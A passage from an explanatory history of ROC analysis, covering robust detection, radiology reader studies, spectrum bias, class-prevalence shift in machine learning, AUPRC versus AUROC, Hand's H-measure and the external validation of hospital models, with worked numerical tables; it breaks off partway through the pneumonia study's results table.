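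For the Gaussian detector with N(0, 1) for the negatives and N(2, 1) for the positives, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading x is 2x − 2. If ε is 1% for both classes, the limits are about 19 and 1/19, or ±2.94 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the detector combines ten readings that contain no signal, nine of them at 0 and the tenth a burst of interference at 15. The ordinary test adds nine values of −2 and one of 28 to get 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of a signal. The clipped test counts the burst as 2.94 instead of 28, so its total is about −15, or odds of more than three million to 1 against a signal.

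Huber proved that the pair he had constructed is the worst case for this test. If the readings are independent, no other distributions in the two sets give a higher FPR or a lower TPR. He also proved that no other test has a better worst case. Unlike an ROC curve, these results cover every population in a specified neighbourhood of the tested one, including populations nobody has measured.

For a single reading with the threshold at 2.326, the Gaussian detector has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 37.2%. If 1% of the readings in each class can take any value, then in the worst case all the contaminated negatives raise an alarm and none of the contaminated positives do. The FPR is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.99 × 1% + 1%, or just under 2%, and the TPR at least 36.8%.

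By the same calculation, the guarantee is of little use for a detector that needs a very low FPR. A radar with an intended rate of one false alarm per million single readings could have a realised rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times as high. Combining many readings helps, because a single burst can then no longer outweigh the rest. But the engineer has to choose ε in advance, and the contamination has to be a small fraction of the data.

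A change in the general noise level breaks that condition. If exponential noise doubles in power, readings near zero become half as common. The new distribution then contains at most half of the old one, so it counts as a contaminated version of the old one only if ε is at least 50%. A guarantee that covers so large an ε would have to allow half of all noise readings to raise false alarms. Clipping protects a radar from occasional bursts of interference, but when the noise doubles, the radar still needs a threshold that adjusts to the noise level.

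## Medical diagnosis, 1960 to 1988

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray needs a threshold, a degree of suspicion above which they report disease. An engineer can look up the threshold of a radar receiver, but a radiologist's threshold is a personal judgment and may differ from a colleague's. This made it hard to compare readers or the machines they used, and it is the main reason radiology adopted the ROC curve.

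Medicine already had two measures of diagnostic accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms in 1947, according to Feinstein in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. But a sensitivity and specificity pair describes only one operating point, so two readers who would rank films in the same order of suspicion can seem to differ in skill if one requires stronger evidence to call a film positive.

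In *Logical Analysis in Roentgenology* (1960), the American radiologist Lee Lusted plotted false-positive rates against false-negative rates from published studies of chest X-ray reading. The results lay roughly along one curve, so differences in readers' caution rather than skill could have caused much of the apparent disagreement.

The same doubt affects comparisons between imaging systems. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, consider an observer who finds more lesions with one system than with another but also raises more false alarms. The first system may show lesions more clearly, or the observer may have relaxed the threshold, perhaps without noticing. One TPR and one FPR for each system are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

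*Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) gives a numerical version with two imaginary tests and 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called positive | 140 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Healthy patients called positive | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| TPR | 70% | 40% |
| FPR | 10% | 4% |
| Correct decisions | 87% | 87% |

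Tests A and B are right equally often, but B misses twice as many ill patients. B may still be as good a test as A. If the two tests' results lie on the same ROC curve, a hospital could make B perform exactly like A by lowering B's threshold. If A's curve lies above B's everywhere, no threshold will make B as good. Researchers need more points on each curve to tell whether B is as good.

Researchers can rescore the results of a numerical blood test at as many thresholds as they like. A radiologist who has answered only yes or no would have to reread the whole set of images for each threshold, applying a stricter or more lenient standard each time. Metz considered this usually impractical.

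### The rating method

Experimental psychologists had found a method that requires only one reading of each image. The reader assigns the image to one of several confidence categories, usually five, and the researcher treats each boundary between categories as a threshold.

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) illustrate the method with one reader's ratings of 109 computed tomography (CT) images from patients with neurological problems.

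| | Definitely normal | Probably normal | Questionable | Probably abnormal | Definitely abnormal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

The strictest threshold counts only "definitely abnormal" as an alarm, which flags 33 of the 51 abnormal images and 2 of the 58 normal ones. The next threshold adds "probably abnormal", and each later threshold adds the next category to the left.

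| Ratings that count as an alarm | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 3.4% | 64.7% |
| Probably abnormal or higher | 22.4% | 86.3% |
| Questionable or higher | 32.8% | 90.2% |
| Probably normal or higher | 43.1% | 94.1% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Five categories therefore give four useful points, since the fifth point is always the top right corner. Joining the points with straight lines and adding the areas of the trapezoids underneath gives 0.893.

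Hanley and McNeil show that the Wilcoxon test, a standard comparison of two groups by rank, produces the same number from the ratings. The test counts pairs, as in the earlier X-ray example. Of the 2,958 pairs of a normal and an abnormal image, the reader rated the abnormal one higher in 2,487 and gave both the same rating in 310, which again gives 0.893. This equivalence holds for score distributions of any shape. That mattered because some investigators had come to distrust ROC analysis for relying on Gaussian curves.

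The area under the ROC curve measures the combined performance of the reader and the machine. Metz pointed out that a poor curve doesn't show whether the images contain too little information or the reader uses it badly, though testing several readers on the same images helps. A reader whose threshold varies between images also gets a lower curve. Metz thought this was appropriate because inconsistency also does harm in the clinic.

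### The binormal fit

The area of 0.893 is probably too low for this reader. Two images in the same category rarely look equally suspicious, and a reader who had to choose between them would do better than a coin toss. Straight lines between the points give no credit for that. Most researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve, on the assumption that normal and abnormal images produce two normal distributions of suspicion, possibly with different spreads. This is the binormal model. In the notation of the earlier Gaussian example, its curve is

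TPR = Φ(a + b Φ⁻¹(FPR)), with a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁.

If one converts both rates with Φ⁻¹, the curve becomes a straight line with intercept a and slope b. Researchers in the 1970s could buy graph paper with the axes already converted, plot their points and draw the line by eye. For the CT data, the converted points are:

| Φ⁻¹(FPR) | −1.82 | −0.76 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(TPR) | 0.38 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.57 |

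A line with a = 1.65 and b = 0.71 passes close to all four. The slope implies that suspicion varies about 1.4 times as much among abnormal images as among normal ones. The area under the curve is

AUROC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²)) = Φ(1.65/1.23) = 0.91.

Metz warns against fitting the line by ordinary least squares, which assumes that only the vertical positions contain error, because both rates here come from limited samples. Specialised programs instead searched for the a and b that made the observed ratings most probable. One such program gave Hanley and McNeil an area of 0.911 for these data. This amounts to assuming that the reader would have ordered about two thirds of the 310 tied pairs correctly, a believable share, rather than the half assumed by the trapezoidal method.

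The fit has less support at the left edge of the graph. At an FPR of 0.1%, the fitted curve predicts a TPR of about 29%. But with only 58 normal images, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 1.7%, so the data cannot test that prediction. It comes entirely from the assumed shape of the two distributions.

Chance also affects the whole area. Hanley and McNeil estimated a standard error of about 0.03 for the CT reader and calculated how many cases a comparison of two tests would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 at a one-sided 5% significance level, researchers need 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases for each test. That figure assumes that each test is used on different patients. When both tests are used on the same patients, fewer are needed, because a set of patients who are unusually hard to diagnose lowers both areas.

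### Six radiologists and 118 mammograms

John Swets, whose experiments with Tanner had separated observers' sensitivity from their willingness to say yes, presented these methods to a wider scientific audience in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems* (1988). One of his examples was a study in which six radiologists rated 118 mammograms in five categories, first in the standard way and then with help. *Enhancing and evaluating diagnostic accuracy* (Swets, Getty and Pickett, 1991) describes two such aids. A checklist guides the radiologist in scoring each important feature of the image, and a computer program combines the scores into an estimated probability of cancer.

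Adding up the ratings from the strictest category downwards gives four ROC points for each way of reading, as for the CT images. The areas are as follows.

| | Standard | Aided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoids | about 0.79 | about 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Binormal fit | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

On the fitted areas, the radiologists would rank 81 out of 100 random pairs correctly without the aids and 87 with them, so the aids remove about a third of the ranking errors. The trapezoidal areas are lower in both columns, as expected with only five categories, but the two methods show a similar gain. However, comparing a trapezoidal area from one publication with a fitted area from another would introduce a discrepancy of up to a third of the aids' effect.

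Swets argued that ROC analysis provides the only available measure of accuracy unaffected by decision bias or prior probabilities. Decision bias is the reader's inclination to say yes. If the aids had only made the radiologists more inclined to suspect cancer, the area would have stayed at 0.81. Prior probabilities are the prevalence of each condition, which affects simpler measures such as the share of correct decisions. With the same TPR and FPR, that share falls from 87% to 78% for Metz's test A if 60% of patients are ill instead of 17%.

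Because of this independence, Swets felt able to use one scale to compare medical imaging with weather forecasting, lie detection, materials testing, information retrieval and aptitude tests. The independence is also a limitation because, as Hanley and McNeil note, the area describes only the potential to discriminate and leaves out how common the disease is and how serious each error is. Much later, researchers proposed a measure called net benefit that takes both into account.

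Swets also qualified his comparison. He considered the measure sound but doubted the data behind many published values, partly because the cases in a test may not represent the population that the system serves. For remedies he referred to Begg and McNeil (1988), who reviewed biases in studies of radiological tests. One is incomplete verification. If only patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, the cancers that the scan missed are not counted and the TPR looks too high. Begg and McNeil also list the problem of extrapolation, since a test may work differently with other patients, hospitals or radiologists.

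### The spectrum of patients

In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study with too narrow a range of ill and healthy patients can make a test look better than it is. They gave two examples of tests that seemed promising at first but later disappointed. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release into the blood, and the other used the dye nitro-blue tetrazolium to look for bacterial infection. Studying a broader range of patients, and keeping the reading of the test separate from the final diagnosis, might have prevented this.

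The objection is that sensitivity and specificity themselves change with the case mix, and so does the ROC curve. This problem is more fundamental than the familiar one that a positive result is less likely to be correct when a disease is rare.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this happens. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a true fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, but a laboratory measures glucose with some error. The closer a person's true value is to 7.0, the more often that error changes the diagnosis. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L and everyone in each group has the same true value.

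| True glucose of the ill | True glucose of the healthy | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 5.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 1.00 |
| 9.0 | 6.8 | nearly 100% | 34% | 0.999 |
| 7.2 | 6.8 | 66% | 34% | 0.71 |

The laboratory, measurement error and threshold are the same in every row. In the second row, the healthy people are close to having diabetes, and a third of them get false positives even though the ranking is almost perfect, which is an operating-point failure. In the last row, the ill people barely meet the definition of diabetes, and the ranking fails as well.

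People's true values vary, so the loss of accuracy depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people were ill. In the first, the true values followed a single bell curve, with many people near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the ill and the healthy formed two separate clusters, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. A positive result would be right 81% of the time in the first population and 96% in the second. Investigators can create two separate clusters by accident if they recruit ill patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general public.

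False positives can come from other diseases as well as from measurement error. Kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs, for example, can raise B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure. A study that compares heart patients with healthy volunteers will include few people who have these conditions but not heart failure, but a ward of breathless patients may include many, which raises the FPR.

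Swets's own group measured the effect of case difficulty in mammography. In the 1991 study, six radiologists read about 150 cases, including normal breasts, benign lesions and malignant lesions, first in their usual way and later with the two aids. The researchers then repeated the analysis, leaving out more of the easier cases each time. Accuracy fell substantially at each step, but less with the aids than without them. For the hardest subsets, the aids raised sensitivity by about 0.15 at a specificity of 0.85. In their test of the aids, D'Orsi, Getty and Swets (1992) report a gain of about 0.05 for the full set of cases and about 0.15 for a harder subset. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how many easy cases the investigators include.

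The study probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The researchers defined difficulty by the radiologists' own judgements in the standard reading, so a case could count as hard partly because the readers happened to judge it badly that time. They would tend to do better on such cases in a second reading even without any aids. Evidence from an exercise test for coronary artery disease avoids this problem because the patients were grouped by systolic blood pressure. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study by Moons and colleagues in which the likelihood ratio of a positive result (TPR divided by FPR) was 17.0 in patients with a pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with a higher one. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise the chance to 94% in the first group and 79% in the second.

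### Whether Swets's caveat is enough

Researchers who promoted the ROC curve knew that the spectrum of patients could affect it. Metz stated that the curve does not depend on prevalence, but added in a footnote that it may depend on the mix of early and advanced disease, and that the healthy cases should include normal variants in realistic proportions. Swets likewise warned about unrepresentative samples. Their advice is a good answer to Ransohoff and Feinstein when a hospital tests a system on a fair sample of its own patients and then uses it on similar patients.

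Swets treated an unrepresentative sample as a defect in the data that leaves the measure sound. This argument is less convincing for a test that many hospitals will use. Perfectly representative samples from a screening programme and a cancer clinic would give different areas under the ROC curve, and both would be correct. Neither area is the accuracy of the test in general, so differences between mammography and weather forecasting on a single scale also reflect how hard the cases in each sample happen to be.

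A change in prevalence does not affect a published area if nothing else changes, but in practice the kind of patient can change too. Family doctors see fewer ill patients than hospitals do, and those patients are often at an earlier stage of illness. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in one out of three. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. At that rate, specificity would be 2 to 10 points lower at a prevalence of 30% than at 10%.

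Even the choice between two scanners can depend on which patients are sampled. Metz and colleagues imagine one scanner that is better at detecting cancer spread diffusely through the liver and another that is better at detecting single nodules. A study that pools both kinds of patient might find the scanners equal. That result would be correct for the patients studied, but it would mislead a clinic where almost everyone has the same form of the disease, or where another test has already ruled out one form.

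## Machine learning and changing class proportions, 1989 to 2011

Machine learning researchers long compared programs by accuracy, the share of cases a program classifies correctly. In *Signal Detection Theory: Valuable Tools for Evaluating Inductive Learning*, Spackman (1989) recommended ROC curves instead and described using them with neural networks, genetic search and programs that learn symbolic rules. Others took up the idea over the next decade, partly because an ROC curve does not depend on prevalence. When fraud becomes more or less common, for example, a bank may still be able to use the curve it measured earlier for its fraud detector, depending on why the amount of fraud changed.

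### The case against accuracy

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett (2001) imagine a population with 999 negatives for every positive. A program that calls every case negative is right 99.9% of the time but finds none of the positives. They report that ratios of 100 to 1 are common in fraud detection, and that ratios in other applications have exceeded a million to one. Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they doubt is true in any real field.

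Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, tested six learning algorithms on six sets of medical data. One set recorded bleeding after heart surgery, and he defined the heaviest quarter of blood losses as excessive. C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, hardly ever predicted excessive bleeding. Its accuracy looked acceptable because calling every patient normal would be right about 75% of the time, but its AUROC was very low.

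Accuracy and AUROC generally ranked the algorithms similarly, but AUROC distinguished them better. Differences in AUROC were significant at the 1% level on all six datasets, while differences in accuracy reached only the 5% level on two of them. Bradley recommended AUROC to anyone who wanted a single number, and listed its independence of prevalence among its advantages. For a particular application, however, he advised fixing the required sensitivity and choosing the algorithm with the highest specificity at that sensitivity.

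That advice matters because ROC curves often cross. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, compared several algorithms on ten public datasets. A single algorithm had the best curve everywhere on only one of those datasets, and on none of Bradley's six. The most accurate algorithm may therefore be worse than another at a different prevalence, or when misses are more serious.

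### The convex hull

Provost and Fawcett worked out which classifier to use in each situation. The expected cost of an operating point, per case, is

P(positive) × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + P(negative) × FPR × cost of a false alarm.

Two operating points have the same expected cost if the line between them on the ROC graph has the slope

m = (P(negative) / P(positive)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

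The same ratio gave the optimal likelihood-ratio threshold for a radar receiver. Prevalence and error costs enter only through m, so a user doesn't need to know them separately. The best classifier lies on the highest line with slope m.

In their example, negatives outnumber positives by five to one. If both errors cost the same, m is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, m is 1/5. If a user applies each of three classifiers to 100 positives and 500 negatives, the total costs, counting each false alarm as 1, are as follows.

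| Classifier | FPR | TPR | Cost if m = 5 | Cost if m = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 75 | 1,275 |
| B | 20% | 65% | 135 | 975 |
| C | 40% | 95% | 205 | 325 |

A is best in the first case and C in the second. B is never best, whatever the prevalence and costs, because it lies below the straight line from A to C on the graph. Using C on a random three sevenths of cases and A on the rest gives a point on that line with the same FPR as B, 20%, and a higher TPR, 69%.

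The ROC convex hull is the upper boundary of all such lines, including those to the two corners where a classifier never or always raises an alarm. Only classifiers on the hull can be optimal, so the user can discard the others. Provost and Fawcett proposed keeping the rest as a hybrid and choosing between them when the conditions are known. For one dataset, on recognising grass in images of roads, the hybrid would use naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, when m is below 0.38 and a group of decision trees when it is above.

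They called a classifier robust if it performs at least as well as the best available one under any prevalence and any error costs, and proved that the hybrid meets this definition when the goal is to minimise expected cost. The definition covers only changes in prevalence and error costs. The proof treats each classifier's TPR and FPR as fixed and assumes that the user has estimated them well. If the inputs within a class change, the ROC points move, and the old hull may no longer include the best classifier.

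Provost and Fawcett also suggested a control that lets users who don't know the new conditions raise or lower the FPR. An operator who gets too many false alarms, for example, would lower it. This can repair an operating-point failure but not a ranking failure.

### Why prevalence changes

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, objected that a change in prevalence often brings other changes with it. They argued that one should not expect an old ROC curve to predict new performance when the class depends causally on the attributes, or when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

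They illustrated the first with a textbook example about a golfer who plays whenever the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. Suppose the weather and his commitments are independent, and a classifier whose only input is the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day.

| | Pleasant days | Free days | Days with golf | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 33% |
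| The weather improves | 80% | 50% | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| The golfer retires | 50% | 90% | 45% | 100% | 9% |

Golf becomes more common in both later rows, but the FPR doubles in one and falls by almost three quarters in the other. The old curve and the new prevalence would not have been enough to predict either change.

Bayes' rule shows when the curve stays put. Write p(x) for how often an input x occurs, r(x) for the probability that a case with that input is positive, and π for the prevalence. The class-conditional distributions are

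p(x | positive) = r(x) p(x) / π

p(x | negative) = (1 − r(x)) p(x) / (1 − π).

The TPR at any threshold is the sum of p(x | positive) over the inputs that score above it, and the FPR is the same sum for p(x | negative). Label shift by definition changes neither distribution, so every point on the ROC curve stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A 2025 theorem addresses the relation between AUROC and label shift.

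Label shift does change r(x). If an X-ray is ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy, the odds rule used earlier for radar signals gives a patient with that X-ray a 9% chance of illness when prevalence is 1%, and a 71% chance when it is 20%. A detector that reports probabilities would need recalibrating, but it would still rank patients in the same order.

Under covariate shift, r(x) stays the same and p(x) changes to some other distribution q(x), with a new prevalence π′. The distribution of inputs among the positives becomes

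r(x) q(x) / π′ = p(x | positive) × (q(x) / p(x)) × (π / π′).

Inputs that have become more common make up a larger share of both the positives and the negatives. The positives keep their old distribution only if q(x)/p(x) equals π′/π for every input found among them, and the negatives keep theirs only if it equals (1 − π′)/(1 − π) for every input found among them. An input that can belong to either class must satisfy both conditions, which is possible only if π′ = π and nothing has shifted. The score distributions could still happen to stay the same, for example if the shift only exchanges inputs that have equal scores and equal risks, but in general the ROC curve moves.

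The ROC curve can change a lot even when prevalence stays the same. Suppose that a detector sorts people into three groups with risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, and that these risks are correct in two towns.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Second town | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 0.64 |

If only the high-risk group raises an alarm, the TPR is 72% and the FPR is 8% in the first town, compared with 18% and 2% in the second. A health service that checked only whether the disease had become more common would have no reason to expect these differences.

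### The reply, and its exception

In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) accepted the point about golf but argued that it applies mainly to fields where the attributes cause the class (X → Y), such as prognosis. Where the class causes the attributes (Y → X), as in diagnosis, prevalence can change simply because whatever produces the positives becomes more active.

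One of their examples is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes using a heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail to heat properly more often, and the factory produces more poorly coated tubes. Poor coatings still produce the same test readings as before, so this is label shift and the ROC curve does not change. An epidemic is also label shift, as long as the organism does not mutate.

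They then described a Y → X field in which the curve can fail. Fawcett and Provost had worked on detecting mobile phone fraud, where both fraudsters and legitimate customers come in several kinds, such as business users and teenagers. If one kind grows faster than another, the mix within the class changes, and the TPR or FPR may change too. This is Webb and Ting's second situation, and the spectrum of patients affects a medical test in the same way.

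Suppose a fraud detector has a TPR of 0.95 on an easy type of fraud and 0.40 on a hard type. The overall TPR is the average of the two, weighted by how common each type is. If 80% of frauds are easy, it is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84.

If 20% are easy, it is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51.

The detector now misses 49% of positives, up from 16%, though it is as good at detecting each type as before. When the negatives don't change, the AUROC is also an average over the types, weighted by their shares of the positives. If it is 0.98 for the easy type and 0.80 for the hard one, the same change in mix lowers the overall AUROC from 0.94 to 0.84, which is a ranking failure.

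The bank could easily overlook this. Suppose there are 800 easy frauds and 200 hard ones a month at first, and the hard ones then increase to 3,200 a month while the easy ones stay at 800. The detector used to catch 840 frauds a month and now catches 2,040. Its FPR hasn't changed, so a manager who sees only the alarms that investigators confirm would conclude that it is working better than before. But the number of frauds it misses each month has risen from 160 to 1,960.

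A bank that knows the TPR for each type of fraud can recalculate its overall TPR whenever it learns the new mix of types. But it first has to recognise the types, and it has no TPR for a type that did not exist when it ran the test.

Fawcett and Flach ended by asking how often the assumption of stable classes fails, how much harm this does, and what researchers should use instead. They admitted that the first two questions may be hard to answer. They still considered ROC graphs better than accuracy, and argued that researchers had little reason to change without an alternative. Their argument best supports using ROC graphs to compare classifiers on a given population. Webb and Ting's objection applies when a user wants to predict performance on a later population. The user then needs some reason to believe that both classes have kept the same composition, and evidence from phone fraud, Fawcett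 and Flach's own field, supports this objection.

### What an unchanged curve hides

Even pure label shift, which leaves the curve alone, can make a detector useless. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

For a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, prevalence has the following effect on 100,000 cases.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
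|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The operating point is the same in every row. If someone tests the detector on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which is convenient when positives are scarce, about one alarm in 90 will be false. When the detector is used where the prevalence is 0.1%, 11 out of 12 alarms will be false.

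Reaching 90% precision at that prevalence with the same TPR would require an FPR of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. As in the radar example, differences this far to the left of the ROC graph hardly affect the AUROC.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve shows such differences by plotting precision against TPR (called recall in this context) at every threshold. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so in a population where 0.1% are positive the baseline is 0.1%. The area under the curve, the AUPRC, summarises the plot and is often estimated by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn and averaging the resulting precisions.

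For the ten chest X-rays in the first example, setting the threshold at each of the five ill patients' scores gives precisions of 1, 1, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/8, which give an AUPRC of 0.81. Adding 45 healthy patients, as before, leaves the AUROC at 0.78 but lowers the last three precisions, reducing the AUPRC to 0.51.

This sensitivity to prevalence is useful if the test population has the same prevalence as the one where the detector will work. Otherwise it is a drawback, because an AUPRC of 0.81 in one hospital and 0.51 in another might reflect only how many patients are ill. Under label shift, someone who has the ROC curve can calculate the precision for any prevalence using the formula above. A fraud team that can investigate only 500 of 100,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent, can likewise draw the line

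100 × TPR + 99,900 × FPR = 500

on the ROC graph and work at the point where it crosses the hull. Provost and Fawcett proved that this gives the team the best set of cases available from its classifiers.

The AUPRC nevertheless became a popular replacement for the AUROC when positives are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that the AUPRC is widely believed in machine learning to be better when classes are unbalanced. They analysed how each measure responds to a model's mistakes and concluded that the AUPRC is not generally better. They also found that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common, and so widen disparities between groups.

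The ten X-rays show that the AUROC and the AUPRC weight mistakes differently. The healthy patient at 0.80 ranks just above an ill patient at 0.70, and the healthy patient at 0.50 ranks just above an ill patient at 0.40. Swapping either pair corrects one of the 25 positive-negative pairs and adds 0.04 to the AUROC. The first swap adds 0.05 to the AUPRC and the second only 0.018, because mistakes near the top of the list count for more. If illness is more common in one group of patients, that group's members will tend to have higher scores, so a developer who maximises the AUPRC gains more by correcting mistakes about them.

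Extra weight at the top of the ranking makes sense for the fraud team, which reviews only the first 500 transactions. It makes less sense for a screening programme where a missed illness is equally bad in any group. The choice between the two areas therefore depends on how people will use the scores, not only on whether positives are rare. Neither area gives the precision at the threshold in use, and that precision determines the workload of a team with a fixed threshold.

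### Hand's objection to the area

The AUROC also averages over thresholds that a given user would never choose. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 positives at the top, and the second puts 20 negatives at the bottom. Both order the other 80 cases at random, and both have an AUROC of 0.70. A user who can follow up 20 cases will find 20 positives with the first ranking and 12 or 13 with the second. A user who can follow up 80 will find 42 or 43 with the first and all 50 with the second.

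Critics had long known that the area under the ROC curve is misleading when curves cross. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) argued that the area has a more serious fault, even when the curves do not cross. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) laid out his argument step by step, then answered it.

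Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and about 0.04 if a miss is 25 times as bad. The expected loss at a threshold t, scaled so that it equals the error rate when c is 0.5, is

2 × [c (1 − π) FPR(t) + (1 − c) π (1 − TPR(t))].

If the probability of a positive rises steadily with the score, the best threshold is the score at which that probability equals c. At that score, raising an alarm and not raising one have the same expected loss.

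Researchers who compare classifiers usually don't know c. They can choose weights for its possible values and average the lowest achievable loss over them. Hand showed that if each value of c gets a weight equal to how often the detector assigns that probability to a case, the average comes to

4π (1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

Choosing the classifier with the highest AUROC thus means choosing the one with the lowest average loss, but with the average weighted differently for each classifier. The relative cost of errors depends on the user's problem and should not change with the classifier. Hand called the AUROC "fundamentally incoherent in terms of misclassification costs" and compared it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres.

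The effect can be large. The next table shows, for two Gaussian detectors at a prevalence of 50%, how much weight goes to situations where neither error is more than three times as serious as the other.

| Negatives and positives | AUROC | Weight implied by the AUROC | Weight in the H-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 0.76 | 67% | 69% |
| N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) | 0.92 | 27% | 69% |

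The stronger detector assigns most cases a probability close to 0 or 1, so its AUROC mostly reflects situations in which one error is much worse than the other. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector, 6c(1 − c) by default, which favours costs that are fairly equal. It is

H = 1 − L / L_max,

where L is the average loss with these weights and L_max is the average loss of a detector that cannot tell the classes apart. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that it has become widely adopted, and they answer users' questions about its coherence and about how to choose the weights.

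Flach and colleagues agreed that the AUROC is a coherent measure of ranking, but disputed Hand's claim that it is an incoherent measure of classification. Hand's result assumes that the user always picks the best threshold for each c. Flach and colleagues considered this too optimistic, because few users would know the best threshold, and a threshold that is optimal on validation data may not be optimal on the test data.

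So they dropped the assumption and set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, without regard to the costs. They also combined prevalence and costs into a single number between 0 and 1, called skew, and gave every value of it equal weight. The expected loss is then

(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The expected loss ranges from 0.25 for a perfect ranking, where badly placed thresholds still cause errors, to 0.75 for a reversed one. The weights no longer depend on the classifier, so Hand's criticism that the AUROC is incoherent does not apply to this interpretation. But hardly anyone sets a threshold by picking a case at random, so the AUROC still does not predict losses in practice.

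For those who want to assume optimal thresholds, Flach and colleagues preferred the area under the cost curve. This curve, which Drummond and Holte had developed earlier, plots the lowest achievable loss at each skew. Flach and colleagues showed that H is a variant of this area with different weights and with costs in place of skew, and that Hand's weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones. They also disagreed with Hand about prevalence. Hand thought a measure of loss must depend on how common each class is in the data, while Flach and colleagues preferred to treat prevalence as another condition that can vary.

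H and the AUROC are both calculated from the score distributions of the two classes in the test, using thresholds that move with those distributions. As a result, neither measure changes when a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount, even if the clinic keeps its old threshold.

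## Hospital models tested at other hospitals, 2018 to 2023

Developers of medical prediction models usually calculate the AUROC on patients they set aside before training. These patients' data come from the same hospitals, scanners and record systems as the training data. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups measured the AUROC of models at other hospitals. It was often lower, and the reasons for the drop were harder to determine than its size.

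### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers suggest two reasons for the gap. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted an image as pneumonia when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

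They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
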